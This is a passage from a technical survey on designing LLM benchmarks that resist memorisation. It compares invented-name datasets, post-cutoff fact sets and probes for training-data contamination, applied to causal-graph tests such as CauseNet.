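Ratings from a language model are cheaper. When Li and Russo prompt a model to generate variable descriptions, they also ask it to judge how well the variables fit together and how realistic the scenario is, but they do not report those judgements. But models may be poor judges of plausibility. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that current models handled formal logic very well but struggled to judge plausibility in natural language, the reverse of the usual human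 pattern.

Letting a model reject every match it finds atypical would also be circular, as with iTAG's names, so it is safer to give the model a narrower task. When Yamin and colleagues built stories from web sentences, they had a model check that the sentences for neighbouring links followed logically from each other. The same check on CauseNet's stored sentences would probably catch the moth chain, because one sentence would be about clothes and the next about the ground. The check tests whether a word keeps its meaning from one link to the next, so an atypical but coherent link can stay.

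Even with better scoring, always choosing the match with the lowest score is unwise. Among millions of candidates, that match is likely to score low because of a flaw in the scoring, as a cluster of near-synonyms might. A designer could set limits for vagueness, coherence and similarity between concepts, then choose at random among the matches that meet them. Recording each match's scores would also let researchers check later whether models do better on the more compact graphs.

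## Using invented names or new facts instead

To stop models from answering from memory, some test designers invent names, so that nothing a model has read applies to them. Others keep real names but ask only about facts newer than the model's training. Both methods can produce more novel items than matching concepts in CauseNet, often with a better answer key, but neither can easily replace it as a test of real causal knowledge.

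### Renaming a piece of the real world

SynthWorlds starts from a knowledge base, as the CauseNet protocol does. Gu and colleagues took a connected piece of Wikidata around popular topics and renamed the people, places and organisations in it. A new name has to suit the kind of thing it refers to, so a river's name still sounds like a river's, and related names have to change together. Vancouver becomes Metronis, for example, and George Vancouver, whom the city is named after, becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates move forward by 39 years. The science fiction author Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974.

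A language model then writes an article about each entry, using the invented names. If the article used Austria's real name, the model might add a memorised fact about Vienna, but it has no memorised facts about an invented country. The program then swaps the real names back in, producing a second set of articles that is otherwise identical. Each set has 6,290 articles, according to the paper's summary table (its introduction gives 6,920), and about 161,000 facts. The facts in the invented set are true by definition, so an error in Wikidata doesn't make its answers wrong.

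Building both sets cost $372 in model fees, and about half of that paid for checking whether the false names hid the articles' real subjects. The researchers told GPT-5-mini that each article described something real under a false name, asked it to guess the real subject, and removed every article it guessed correctly. A stronger model might identify more of the subjects.

Human reviewers compared 798 facts with the articles and found no contradictions. Another researcher accepted all 30 question pairs in a sample, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. But a sample question from the set with real names asks when someone began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the program failed to change back.

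### The knowledge advantage gap

The two sets differ only in their names and dates, so comparing a model's scores on them shows how much its knowledge of the real world helps. Gu and colleagues call the difference the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S,

where P_R is the score with real names and P_S the score with invented ones. They measured it on two tasks. The first has 1,200 questions that combine facts from several articles, such as "Where does the chairperson of Sirindhorn, Princess Royal's family live?" The second has 1,000 navigation problems, in which a model has to get from one article to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for the questions and the percentage of targets reached for navigation.

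| Task | Help given | Model | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | none | GPT-5-mini | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Questions | none | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Questions | one search | GPT-5-mini | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Questions | one search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Questions | repeated searches | GPT-5-mini | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
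| Questions | repeated searches | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Questions | ten articles, including the right ones | GPT-5-mini | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Questions | ten articles, including the right ones | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| Navigation | links only | GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Navigation | links only | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| Navigation | links and article text | GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
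| Navigation | links and article text | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |

Without documents, the models scored almost nothing on the questions with invented names, so the renaming stops them from answering from memory. A single search helped slightly more on questions with real names, which widened the gap between the two sets of scores. Searching repeatedly while reasoning narrowed the gap.

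When the models were given the right articles, the gap between real and invented names disappeared or reversed. The invented questions are therefore no harder to reason about, and most of the gap in the search conditions comes from finding the articles. With one search, GPT-5-mini's system retrieved 56% of the needed articles for real names and 45% for invented ones. Part of that difference comes from a weakness in the search tool, which uses a language model to index the articles. A designer who wants to measure reasoning alone should supply the articles.

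The gap in navigation was still large when the models could read each page, because knowledge of the world gives a model shortcuts. When GPT-5-mini saw only links, 48% of its steps mentioned something that had not appeared on any page it had visited. One model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page would probably link to pages about Brussels. With the article text, the share fell to 35% for GPT-5-mini, and from 60% to 15% for Gemini.

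The same renaming would not change the rain example. Gu and colleagues change only proper names, because they regard knowledge of ordinary things, such as elections and hospitals, as part of the reasoning they want to test. Heavy rain, floods and road closures are ordinary things too, as are most of the concepts that make good causal variables. A designer could rename these three events drell, vosk and plim, but a model would then need a text that stated how they were related, and the test would become a test of reading.

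### Inventing a whole population

PhantomWiki, a program by Gong and colleagues, uses only invented facts. It creates family trees, links friends at random, and gives each person a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then fills in templates to produce short articles with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." The articles are dull, but when the team had a language model write them instead, it introduced factual errors.

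A set of grammar rules generates the questions, each with a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language. To identify the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend, for example, the query finds everyone who likes birdwatching, then their friends, then the sons of those friends' siblings. The program contains every fact about its world, so its answer key is complete, unlike one from CauseNet. Generating a world of 1,000 people takes about three seconds, and one of 100,000 takes less than six minutes, with no model fees.

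The designer can vary the number of reasoning steps and the number of articles separately. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 (in percent) at each population size.

| How GPT-4o received the articles | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 50.7 | 41.0 | too long to fit |
| One search, with a direct answer | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Repeated searches while reasoning | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |

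A single search usually fails because the question doesn't include the names of the people in the middle of the chain. To find David's friend's nephew, a model has to read David's article to identify the friend before it can look for the friend's article. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

Gong and colleagues argue that PhantomWiki resists contamination because it can generate so many different worlds, but they leave testing this to future work. Later training experiments provide some evidence. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 10,000 questions from 31 PhantomWiki worlds, rewarding correct answers. The models improved on unseen worlds and on questions about the real world. The smallest model's scores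 on the real-world questions rose by between 56% and 131%.

That gain seems to be real skill, since no fact from the invented worlds could help with the real questions. But models trained instead to imitate worked solutions improved on the invented task but not on real questions. A high PhantomWiki score from such a model would be misleading even if every person in the test were new. Developers can now train models on the generator's output, so a benchmark designer should find out whether they have before comparing models.

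Training on invented worlds can also change the knowledge advantage gap. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (*PhantomEnvironments*, 2026) trained four models to search for answers in PhantomWiki worlds and tested them on SynthWorlds. They report that this training closes the gap between scores on real and invented names, while training on real Wikipedia questions keeps or widens it. Their results support the first claim only for the two Qwen models, whose gaps fell from 7.8 to 0.4 points and from 8.0 to −1.5. Llama-3.2-3B's gap fell from 4.8 to 3.8 and Phi-4-mini's rose from 7.0 to 8.4, but chance could explain both changes. After training, all four models scored higher with both real and invented names.

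### Replacing the names in existing questions

A designer can renew a trusted set of questions instead of starting again. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for this called SeedRG. It extracts a graph of the reasoning steps from a question and its supporting text. A language model then replaces each name with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as one composer with another. The program discards the result if the graph has changed, or if a model answers correctly in any of three attempts without the text.

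In one question about the nationality of a band's lead singer, the Hurlingham Reggae Band became Mellow Vibes Harmony. The table compares percentage accuracy on the original and new questions.

| Question set | Model | No text, original | No text, new | Right text, original | Right text, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 43.2 |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 13.5 | 93.2 | 73.0 |
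| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 4.1 | 81.1 | 51.4 |
| WikiHop | GPT-5 | 62.9 | 11.4 | 82.9 | 57.1 |
| WikiHop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 92.9 | 78.6 |
| WikiHop | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 5.7 | 81.4 | 57.1 |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 75.0 | 14.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 | 17.0 | 99.0 | 86.0 |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 | 16.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 |

Accuracy without the text fell by between 67% and 97%. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of at least 78%, but the reduction was smaller for Claude on HotpotQA and WikiHop.

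Accuracy with the right text also fell, by between 6 and 41 points. SeedRG may have damaged some of the questions, for example by changing a name in one place but not in another. Liu and colleagues report automatic checks but no human review of the new questions. The models may also have answered some of the original questions from memory even when they had the text. That is less likely to explain much of the fall, because SynthWorlds also replaced names and its models did no worse when they had the right articles. Each set has only 70 to 100 questions, so individual scores could be off by about 10 points.

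SeedRG is still useful for comparing search methods. Across four methods, GPT-5 scored between 84% and 87% on the original HotpotQA questions and between 30% and 47% on the new ones. Damaged questions would probably lower all four scores, so they do not easily explain the wider spread between methods.

Asking a language model to write entirely new questions worked less well. It was told to make them unanswerable without the text, but the three models still answered 18% to 53% of them from memory. One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, a famous film. Another was about a supposedly invented band, The Echoes, but one model named the guitarist of a real band with that name. Designers should therefore check invented names against real ones.

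### Asking about facts newer than the model

A test can keep real names and still be novel if its facts are recent enough. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses facts in Wikidata that changed after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. For example, the answer to "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" changed when he left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. The test pairs that question with a version of Messi's Wikipedia article from after the move. Other questions add a second step, such as asking who coaches the team. Annotators who checked 200 items found about 97% of the answers correct.

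Most of the twelve models did worse on facts from after their cutoff. In a multiple-choice version that included the outdated answer, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the scores on older facts. But some of the decline probably occurred because the models remembered outdated answers. A model that has read many times that Messi plays for Paris may repeat it, whereas it has no former club to recall for an invented footballer. AntiLeakBench is therefore a good test of whether a model follows a document over its own memory, but it is less good at isolating reasoning from memory.

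HybridRAG-Bench, introduced in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses recent documents instead of recent changes. The documents are collections of papers from the preprint server arXiv on reinforcement learning, governance and bioinformatics. A language model extracted a graph from each collection and turned paths in the graphs into 2,869 questions. The best search method raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model tested, from 38–44% to 69–76%.

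The researchers assume that every fact in these questions is newer than the tested models' training data. Their results cast doubt on this, since four models answered 23% to 44% of the questions when replying directly without any documents. New papers also contain old facts, such as how an established method works, and only the wording is new in a question about one of those facts.

Some questions also need little specific knowledge. Counterfactual questions ask how a result would change if, say, the researchers had used a different method. Qwen2.5-72B answered 83% to 92% of these correctly by reasoning step by step without documents, but only 23% to 49% with an ordinary document search. Counterfactual questions make up 18% of the governance set, but about 42% of the model's correct answers there without documents. A language model graded the answers, so lenient marking may also have raised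 these scores.

Facts for a causal discovery test are hard to date. A footballer joins a club on a particular day, but heavy rain did not start causing floods on one. A designer could use new causal findings from recent papers, but researchers have often had little time to confirm them. Extracting the findings from the papers would also add errors. In a separate test, the program behind HybridRAG-Bench recovered only 71% of the facts in its source texts, so a causal answer key built with it would have many gaps.

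### How dated questions go stale

Questions about recent facts become old as soon as developers train on newer data. Lin and colleagues gave sports questions from March 2024 to three Qwen models without documents:

| Model | Stated training cutoff | All sports questions | Questions on fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 24% | 12% |
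| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 33% | 27% |

The newest model did best despite being less than half the size of the others. Better training methods may explain some of the improvement, but the steep increase on fast-changing facts suggests that newer data was the main reason.

The questions in the AntiLeakBench paper stop at August 2024, so they are no longer new to models trained in 2026. Renewing the set takes only a fresh copy of Wikidata and another run of the program, but the supply of new questions is limited. The 15 months up to August 2024 produced 819 single-step questions, or about 55 a month. At that rate, there would be about 165 for testing a model whose training data ended three months ago. A fair comparison of several models needs facts newer than the latest training cutoff among them, which leaves even fewer questions. Each HybridRAG-Bench update needs new papers and new model calls.

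Invented worlds do not go out of date in this way, because their facts never appear in the news. They can still leak if developers train on the published articles. SynthWorlds is more exposed than most, because anyone can download both its real and invented versions and match the names. New names and a new sample from Wikidata would fix this for another few hundred dollars.

### What a wrong cutoff date does

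A test that relies on dates requires knowing when the model's training data ended. If the data ran later than the designer believes, some supposedly new facts are already in the model's memory and its score is too high. If the data ended earlier, some of the facts counted as old are also new to the model, so the test understates the difference in scores between old and new facts.

Both errors occur. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers state, those that the models themselves give, and estimates from testing:

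| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Estimate from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Command R+ | July 2024 | January 2023 | May 2022 and February 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none | September 2023 | July 2024 |

Where the table gives two estimates for one model, the test detected two points where its performance changed. A model's knowledge often becomes sparser before its cutoff, perhaps because people go on writing about an event for years. This may also be why some models in AntiLeakBench began to do worse before their stated cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, since every answer in the table that can be compared with a developer's date is earlier than that date.

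A single cutoff date may not describe a model's knowledge. *Dated Data* (2024) found that the effective cutoff can differ drastically from the reported one and depends on the source of the text. For example, a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 might give only the 2022 version of the tax code. The dates differ partly because recent web crawls contain many old pages and because developers fail to remove all duplicates of older text.

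A training cutoff later than the stated one is the more serious problem for benchmark designers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff may be a few months after the official date, and that a model may deny knowledge of events covered in its training data. The paper gives GPT-4o's official cutoff as October 2023, while AntiLeakBench uses December 2023 for a model of the same name. AntiLeakBench had only estimated cutoffs for three of its twelve models.

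The safest rule is to use only facts from after the model's release and to switch off web search during the test. Even then, a fact may have become public before its start date in Wikidata. Clubs announce transfers before players join, and presidents win elections weeks before they take office, so a designer should date a fact by its first announcement.

### Choosing a route

A test that uses invented names cannot show whether a model knows anything about the real world or uses that knowledge well. A model could get a perfect score on PhantomWiki without knowing that heavy rain causes floods. *StressEval* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this limit when it turns a model's mistakes into new questions. For a reasoning mistake, it invents a new set of facts. If the model lacked a fact, such as the maximum channel bandwidth of Wi-Fi 7, it keeps the real source, because an invented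 standard could not show whether the model had learned the real one.

The best method therefore depends on what the test is for. PhantomWiki is best for measuring multi-step reasoning over documents, because its answer key is complete and generating new worlds takes almost no resources. SynthWorlds is better for measuring how much a system depends on familiar names, and its articles are more realistic. SeedRG suits teams that want to keep comparing systems on a question set they already use, as long as people review the new items. AntiLeakBench suits tests of whether a model accepts updated information, and HybridRAG-Bench suits systems that search specialist literature. Matching random structures to CauseNet is still better for testing whether a model can propose real causes and effects from names alone, even though its items are less novel and its answer key is weaker.

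| Route | Novelty | Plausibility | Answer key | Cost | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random structure with real concepts (CauseNet protocol) | New combinations of mostly old facts | Depends on the selection rule | Inherited, with wrong and missing links | Low, plus human review | Graphs are renewable, but the facts stay familiar |
| Random structure with names from a language model (iTAG) | New combinations of familiar ideas | Usually high | Stipulated with a text, a model's opinion without one | Repeated model calls | Renewable, but the style may become familiar |
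| Questions sampled from a knowledge base (KGQAGen, DRBENCHER) | New questions about old facts | High | Inherited, but a program can recheck it | Model calls and human review | Until the facts change or models train on the questions |
| Recent expert graph (Alzheimer's graph) | High at first | High | Inherited from experts who may disagree | Experts' time | Until models train on the study |
| Real facts with invented names (SynthWorlds) | High | High, apart from the unfamiliar names | Stipulated by the articles | About $370 for both sets | Renewable with new names |
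| Invented population (PhantomWiki) | High for facts, low for style | Simple but consistent | Stipulated and complete | Almost nothing | Renewable, but models can train on the generator |
| Existing questions with new names (SeedRG) | High for names, low for reasoning patterns | Depends on the replacements | Stipulated, but replacement can damage it | Several model calls per item, plus human review | Renewable |
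| Facts that changed after the cutoff (AntiLeakBench) | High if the cutoff is right | High | Inherited, about 97% correct in a sample | Low | Until the next model's cutoff |
| Questions from recent papers (HybridRAG-Bench) | Mixed, because new papers repeat old facts | High | Inherited from papers through a language model | Model calls for every paper | Until models train on the papers |

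## Testing whether the finished benchmark can be answered from memory

A benchmark designed to stop models answering from memory can still fail. HybridRAG-Bench used recent papers, for example, but models answered up to 44% of its questions without being given them. Designers therefore need to test the finished items. They can remove the information that an item supplies, show a model part of a graph and ask for the rest, or search training data for the facts behind the answers. Each check detects a different kind of memory, and all of them can miss a model that has trained on similar items.

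### Removing the context

If an answer is true only because a text says so, nobody should be able to answer the question without the text. To check this, a designer gives the model only the question and the answer options, and compares its accuracy with chance. A score well above chance means the model can answer some questions from what it already knows.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, designed a test of deduction with this check in mind. Each item has a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the premises make the statement true, false or uncertain. A program builds the items in three steps:

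1. It draws a random conclusion in symbols and picks one of seven forms of argument, such as modus ponens, that would establish it. It then turns some of the premises into conclusions of further arguments, until the item contains between one and seven arguments.
2. It replaces the symbols with random sentences from GenericsKB-Best, a collection of about a million simple general statements such as "doors are solids". Templates supply 8 to 16 ways of wording each logical form, such as "if x, then y".
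3. It writes the statement to be judged. This is the conclusion if the answer is "true", the conclusion's negation if it is "false", and an unused sentence on the same topic if it is "uncertain".

In one item, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that if either is true, fertilizers contain phosphorus. It follows that fertilizers contain phosphorus. This is also true in the real world, but the program could just as easily have built a paragraph that implied the opposite. So the truth of each statement within its item is random, even though the sentences come from a collection of real facts. A separate program that tried every combination of truth values agreed with the answer key on 6,972 of the 7,000 items (99.6%).

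Chen and colleagues removed the premises from JustLogic and four older benchmarks and gave the questions to GPT-4. The original prompt also told the model to expect roughly equal numbers of each answer. This hint could affect the results, so they repeated the test without it.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without premises | Distance from chance | Distance without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
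| JustLogic | 33.3% | 33.7% | 0.4 points | 2.7 points |
| CLUTRR (stories about families) | 6.3% | 8.3% | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| ProofWriter (invented facts and rules) | 33.3% | 37.0% | 3.7 points | 2.7 points |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by people) | 33.3% | 40.0% | 6.7 points | 9.6 points |
| LogiQA 2.0 (civil service exam questions) | 25.0% | 52.1% | 27.1 points | 25.4 points |

The two prompts give broadly similar results, although JustLogic is closest to chance only with the hint. If the test used all 1,050 items in JustLogic's test set, luck could move the score by up to about 3 points, so neither of its results is clearly different from chance. LogiQA 2.0 clearly fails the test. People wrote its questions and FOLIO's, and Chen and colleagues suspect that human authors tend to make the correct answer agree with reality.

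A model can score near chance even when its knowledge affects its answers. If it judges every statement by its real-world truth, it will be right on some items and wrong on others, and these can cancel out. Knowledge can also pull the score below chance. Llama3-70B got 24.7% on ProofWriter without the premises, 8.6 points below chance.

The check also missed two flaws in JustLogic. First, the program usually wrapped true and false statements in a phrase such as "the claim that x holds true", but did so for only 37.9% of the uncertain ones. A simple classifier trained on other JustLogic items learned this pattern and got 63.2% right from the statement alone. GPT-4 scored near chance on the same task because it had no such training. Second, the content of true and false statements always appears somewhere in the paragraph, while that of uncertain ones does not. A rule based on this overlap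 and on negating phrases got 79.6% right without any reasoning, which was higher than the scores of seven of the ten models in the study.

Chen and colleagues then rescored the models on the items that this rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 88.8% to 83.2% accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.9% to 66.2%. Human participants did slightly better on these items than on the full set, which suggests that they were not using the shortcut. These results are a reason to train a small classifier on the questions alone, in addition to testing a language model without the context.

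Another useful control pairs each question with the paragraph from a different item. The correct answer is then almost always "uncertain", so a model that reasons properly should match the original answers only about 35% of the time, the share of items whose original answer was "uncertain". Llama3-8B matched them 37% of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" every time, but it overuses that answer anyway, so its result is less informative.

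None of this applies to the basic CauseNet test, which has no context to remove. Each question consists only of concept names, and the model is supposed to use what it knows about them, so a score far above chance shows that the test is working as intended. Replacing the names with X1 to X5 would reduce the score to chance, but this would show only that the names matter. The check is useful when an item includes text or numbers that determine the answer, as in iTAG and NoisyCausal. For items that mix supplied facts with familiar names, the knowledge advantage gap from SynthWorlds is a better measure.

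Neutral names do help in one case, when the published graph already uses them. *DMCD* (2026) presents a method that combines language models with statistics, and tests it on a causal graph of a chemical process whose published version labels its variables X1, X2 and so on. Given only those labels, a model could reproduce the graph from memory but could not infer it from the variables' meaning. The method did not recover the graph from the labels, which is evidence against recitation. The same failure would not be evidence against recitation if the graph had been published with meaningful names, because the new labels would also prevent a model that had memorised the graph from recognising it.

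### Asking for the rest of a graph

To find out whether a model has memorised a whole graph, a designer can show it a fragment and ask for the remainder. Srivastava and colleagues used three versions of this test:

- Given the name of the dataset and a random share of the variables, list the other variables.
- Given the name, all the variables and a random share of the arrows, list the other arrows.
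- Given the name and the part of the graph that connects a random share of the variables, complete both the variables and the arrows.

The share was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The table shows some of the F1 scores for six well-known graphs and for four published after the model's training cutoff.

| Graph | Variables, from the dataset's name alone | Arrows, given all variables | Arrows, given all variables and half the arrows |
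|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, respiratory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, complications | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column is the best evidence of memorisation. It is hard to guess a dataset's variables from its name, so a model that lists all 37 variables in Alarm, a network for monitoring patients, was almost certainly trained on text that lists them. The arrows are weaker evidence because a model can work some of them out. For example, most people could draw the four arrows in the Cancer graph from the variable names, since pollution and smoking cause cancer, and cancer affects an X-ray and causes breathlessness.

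The zeros are also hard to interpret. Listing the arrows when all the variables are given is nearly the same task as causal discovery from names, and a method that only questions a language model scored 0.54 on the same Alzheimer's graph. A score of exactly zero may therefore mean that the prompt led the model to decline or to answer in the wrong form. In the third version of the test, a high score was hard to interpret. Given half of the respiratory COVID-19 graph, the model named the missing variables with an F1 of 0.91, but its F1 for the arrows was 0.12. It could probably infer the missing symptoms and lung functions from the context without having seen the graph.

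In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) named the paper that introduced a graph, asked a model for the variables, and then asked for the arrows. As a control for this kind of guessing, they also named two papers that do not exist. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 listed variables anyway, apparently by guessing from the titles. GPT-4 was more cautious, and for several real papers it replied that it had no list of variables. Invented titles are worth including in any test of this kind because they show how much a model can guess.

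The same team later applied the procedure to 35 published graphs in *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025). The paper counts a graph as high-risk if the model lists more than 85% of the true variables and the number it lists is within 15% of the true number. For GPT-4o, the high-risk graphs were Cancer, Asia and Alarm. It reproduced the Cancer graph perfectly and listed four arrows for Asia, all of them among the true eight. For Alarm, it listed 46 arrows, the true number, and the paper reports an F-score of 0.63. That score appears to also give credit for correctly omitting arrows, which is easy in a sparse graph. The paper's error count implies that only about 13 of the 46 arrows were correct, an ordinary F1 of about 0.28, so GPT-4o had memorised nearly all of Alarm's variables but not its structure.

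This difference affected GPT-4o's results on the actual task. Babakov and colleagues count errors per true arrow, with a reversed arrow counting as two errors. GPT-4o made 0.06 errors per arrow on small high-risk graphs and 0.80 on other small graphs. On graphs of 35 to 55 variables, it made 1.43 on Alarm and 0.98 on the others, so recognising the variables did not help. The only small high-risk graphs are Cancer and Asia, teaching examples that are easy to work out, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

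Newer studies use similar probes and get similar results. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* reports that GPT-4o named all 11 variables of the Sachs protein graph, but only 4 of 11 for a cerebral palsy graph and at most one for each of four others. The paper acknowledges that this test cannot rule out earlier exposure. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, listed the arrows of the Asia network almost perfectly from the name alone. For another network, it got 2 of 15 right, and for Alarm it returned an empty list even when told to do its best. An empty list may mean that the model cannot recall the graph, or just that it tends not to guess.

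A grounded random graph has no name to put in the prompt, so a designer has to show the model part of the graph and ask it to complete the rest. Given three of the five concepts in the rain example, a model might well guess "flood", but it should rarely guess the exact missing concepts in a 15-point graph. The designer could run this test before publishing the graphs and repeat it on later models, each time comparing the results with those for unpublished graphs from the same generator. If a later model completes the published graphs better than the unpublished ones, the published graphs have probably entered its training data. This test would detect memory of whole graphs but not of individual links.

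### Searching the training data

Some developers publish their models' training data, so researchers can search it for the individual links. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (which also appeared as *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*), Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) searched the data of two open models, OLMo and BLOOM. In OLMo's data, the phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times, and the reverse claim 99 times. Across both datasets, correct causal relations were on average 12 times as frequent as incorrect ones.

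Searching for exact phrases misses other wordings of the same relation, so Feng and colleagues also searched OLMo's data for passages that contained the first event, the word "causes" and the second event in that order. This finds more passages but also produces false matches. One false match for "lung cancer causes smoking" named two types of lung cancer and then listed smoking among the causes.

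As in the earlier finding, accuracy rises with frequency for CauseNet relations, but not in proportion. Feng and colleagues grouped the relations by how often they occurred and compared accuracy across the groups. For OLMo, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.95, but the ordinary correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was only 0.38. Averaging within groups hides the variation between single relations, so a designer cannot use one relation's count to predict whether a model knows it.

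Such a correlation could arise because common facts are also easier to work out. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each one into ordinary documents between 0 and 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy again rose with the number of insertions (correlation 0.97). Nobody could work out a link between nonsense words, so repetition must have caused the improvement.

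A designer can apply the same approach to a finished benchmark by counting how often each linked pair occurs together, but the counts depend on the tool. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes the limits of Infini-gram, a search index for very large text collections. Infini-gram finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each other, only estimates the count when either term occurs more than 500,000 times, and treats "Flood" and "flood" as different strings. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts sentences that name both entities in a fact and assumes that each such sentence states the fact. It warns that the search has to include other names for the same thing. For CauseNet, a search for "rain" should also cover "rainfall".

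Even rough counts are useful because frequency affects accuracy so much. The small models in *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their data, correctly answered 7.4% of factual questions overall but 66% of those about entities that often occurred together.

The designer could also test Li and Russo's assumption that the full combination of concepts is new by searching for passages that contain all or most of the five concepts. The rain example would probably have many, since news reports often describe floods, landslides and closed roads together. A graph is safer if the search finds no such passages, though the search could miss a paraphrase. If a model's training data is private, the designer can only search an open collection as a substitute, and the developer may have used other sources.

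### Measuring which facts a model already knows

When the training data are private, a designer can test the model's knowledge of the knowledge base instead. Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, did this for Wikidata and DBpedia, a knowledge base that draws on Wikipedia. They used three kinds of task:

- giving the identifier for a name, such as Q405 for the Moon in Wikidata;
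- placing a class in a hierarchy, such as recognising that DBpedia lists journalists under persons;
- completing a fact when either its subject or its object is missing.

A set of Wikidata's most common entities was divided by popularity, measured by how many facts mention each entity. GPT-4 gave the right identifier for 74% of the more popular entities and 48% of the rest, compared with 36% and 19% for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4 also placed 94% of the 36 subclasses of "person" correctly, but only one of the three subclasses of "species".

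Recalling the identifiers is the clearest evidence that a model has learned from the knowledge base or from text that quotes it. A model could learn that journalists are persons from almost any text, but it couldn't work out from general knowledge that the Moon is Q405. CauseNet can't be tested this way because it identifies its concepts by ordinary names. A model that completes a CauseNet fact knows the link, but it could have learned it from other text.

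That is still useful for separating recall of single facts from reasoning about a whole graph. A designer could ask a model about every ordered pair of concepts in a separate conversation, combine the "yes" answers into a graph, and compare its score with the model's score when it has all the concepts at once. In the rain example, a model might answer "yes" to the five real arrows and also to the four indirect effects, such as heavy rain causing a delivery delay. The combined graph would then have nine arrows and an F1 of

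2 × 5 / (9 + 5) ≈ 0.71.

If the same model saw all the concepts together and drew exactly the five correct arrows, its F1 would be 1. Recalling isolated facts could not explain the difference between the two scores, because the model would have had to use the other concepts to decide which effects were indirect. If the two scores were equal, recalling isolated facts could explain the result.

Babakov and colleagues' results on published graphs suggest that such a difference exists. On graphs with up to ten variables, GPT-4o missed 18% of the true arrows when asked about one pair at a time, but it proposed 1.49 false arrows for every true arrow in the graph. When a single prompt listed all the variables, it missed 39% but proposed 0.26 false arrows for every true one. These averages give an F1 of roughly 0.50 for separate pairs and 0.65 for the single prompt. Some of the single prompt's advantage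 may come from GPT-4o recognising the Asia and Cancer graphs, which belong to this group. Grounded random graphs would allow a cleaner comparison, since the model should have no whole graph to recognise.

### Training items that share a meaning but not a wording

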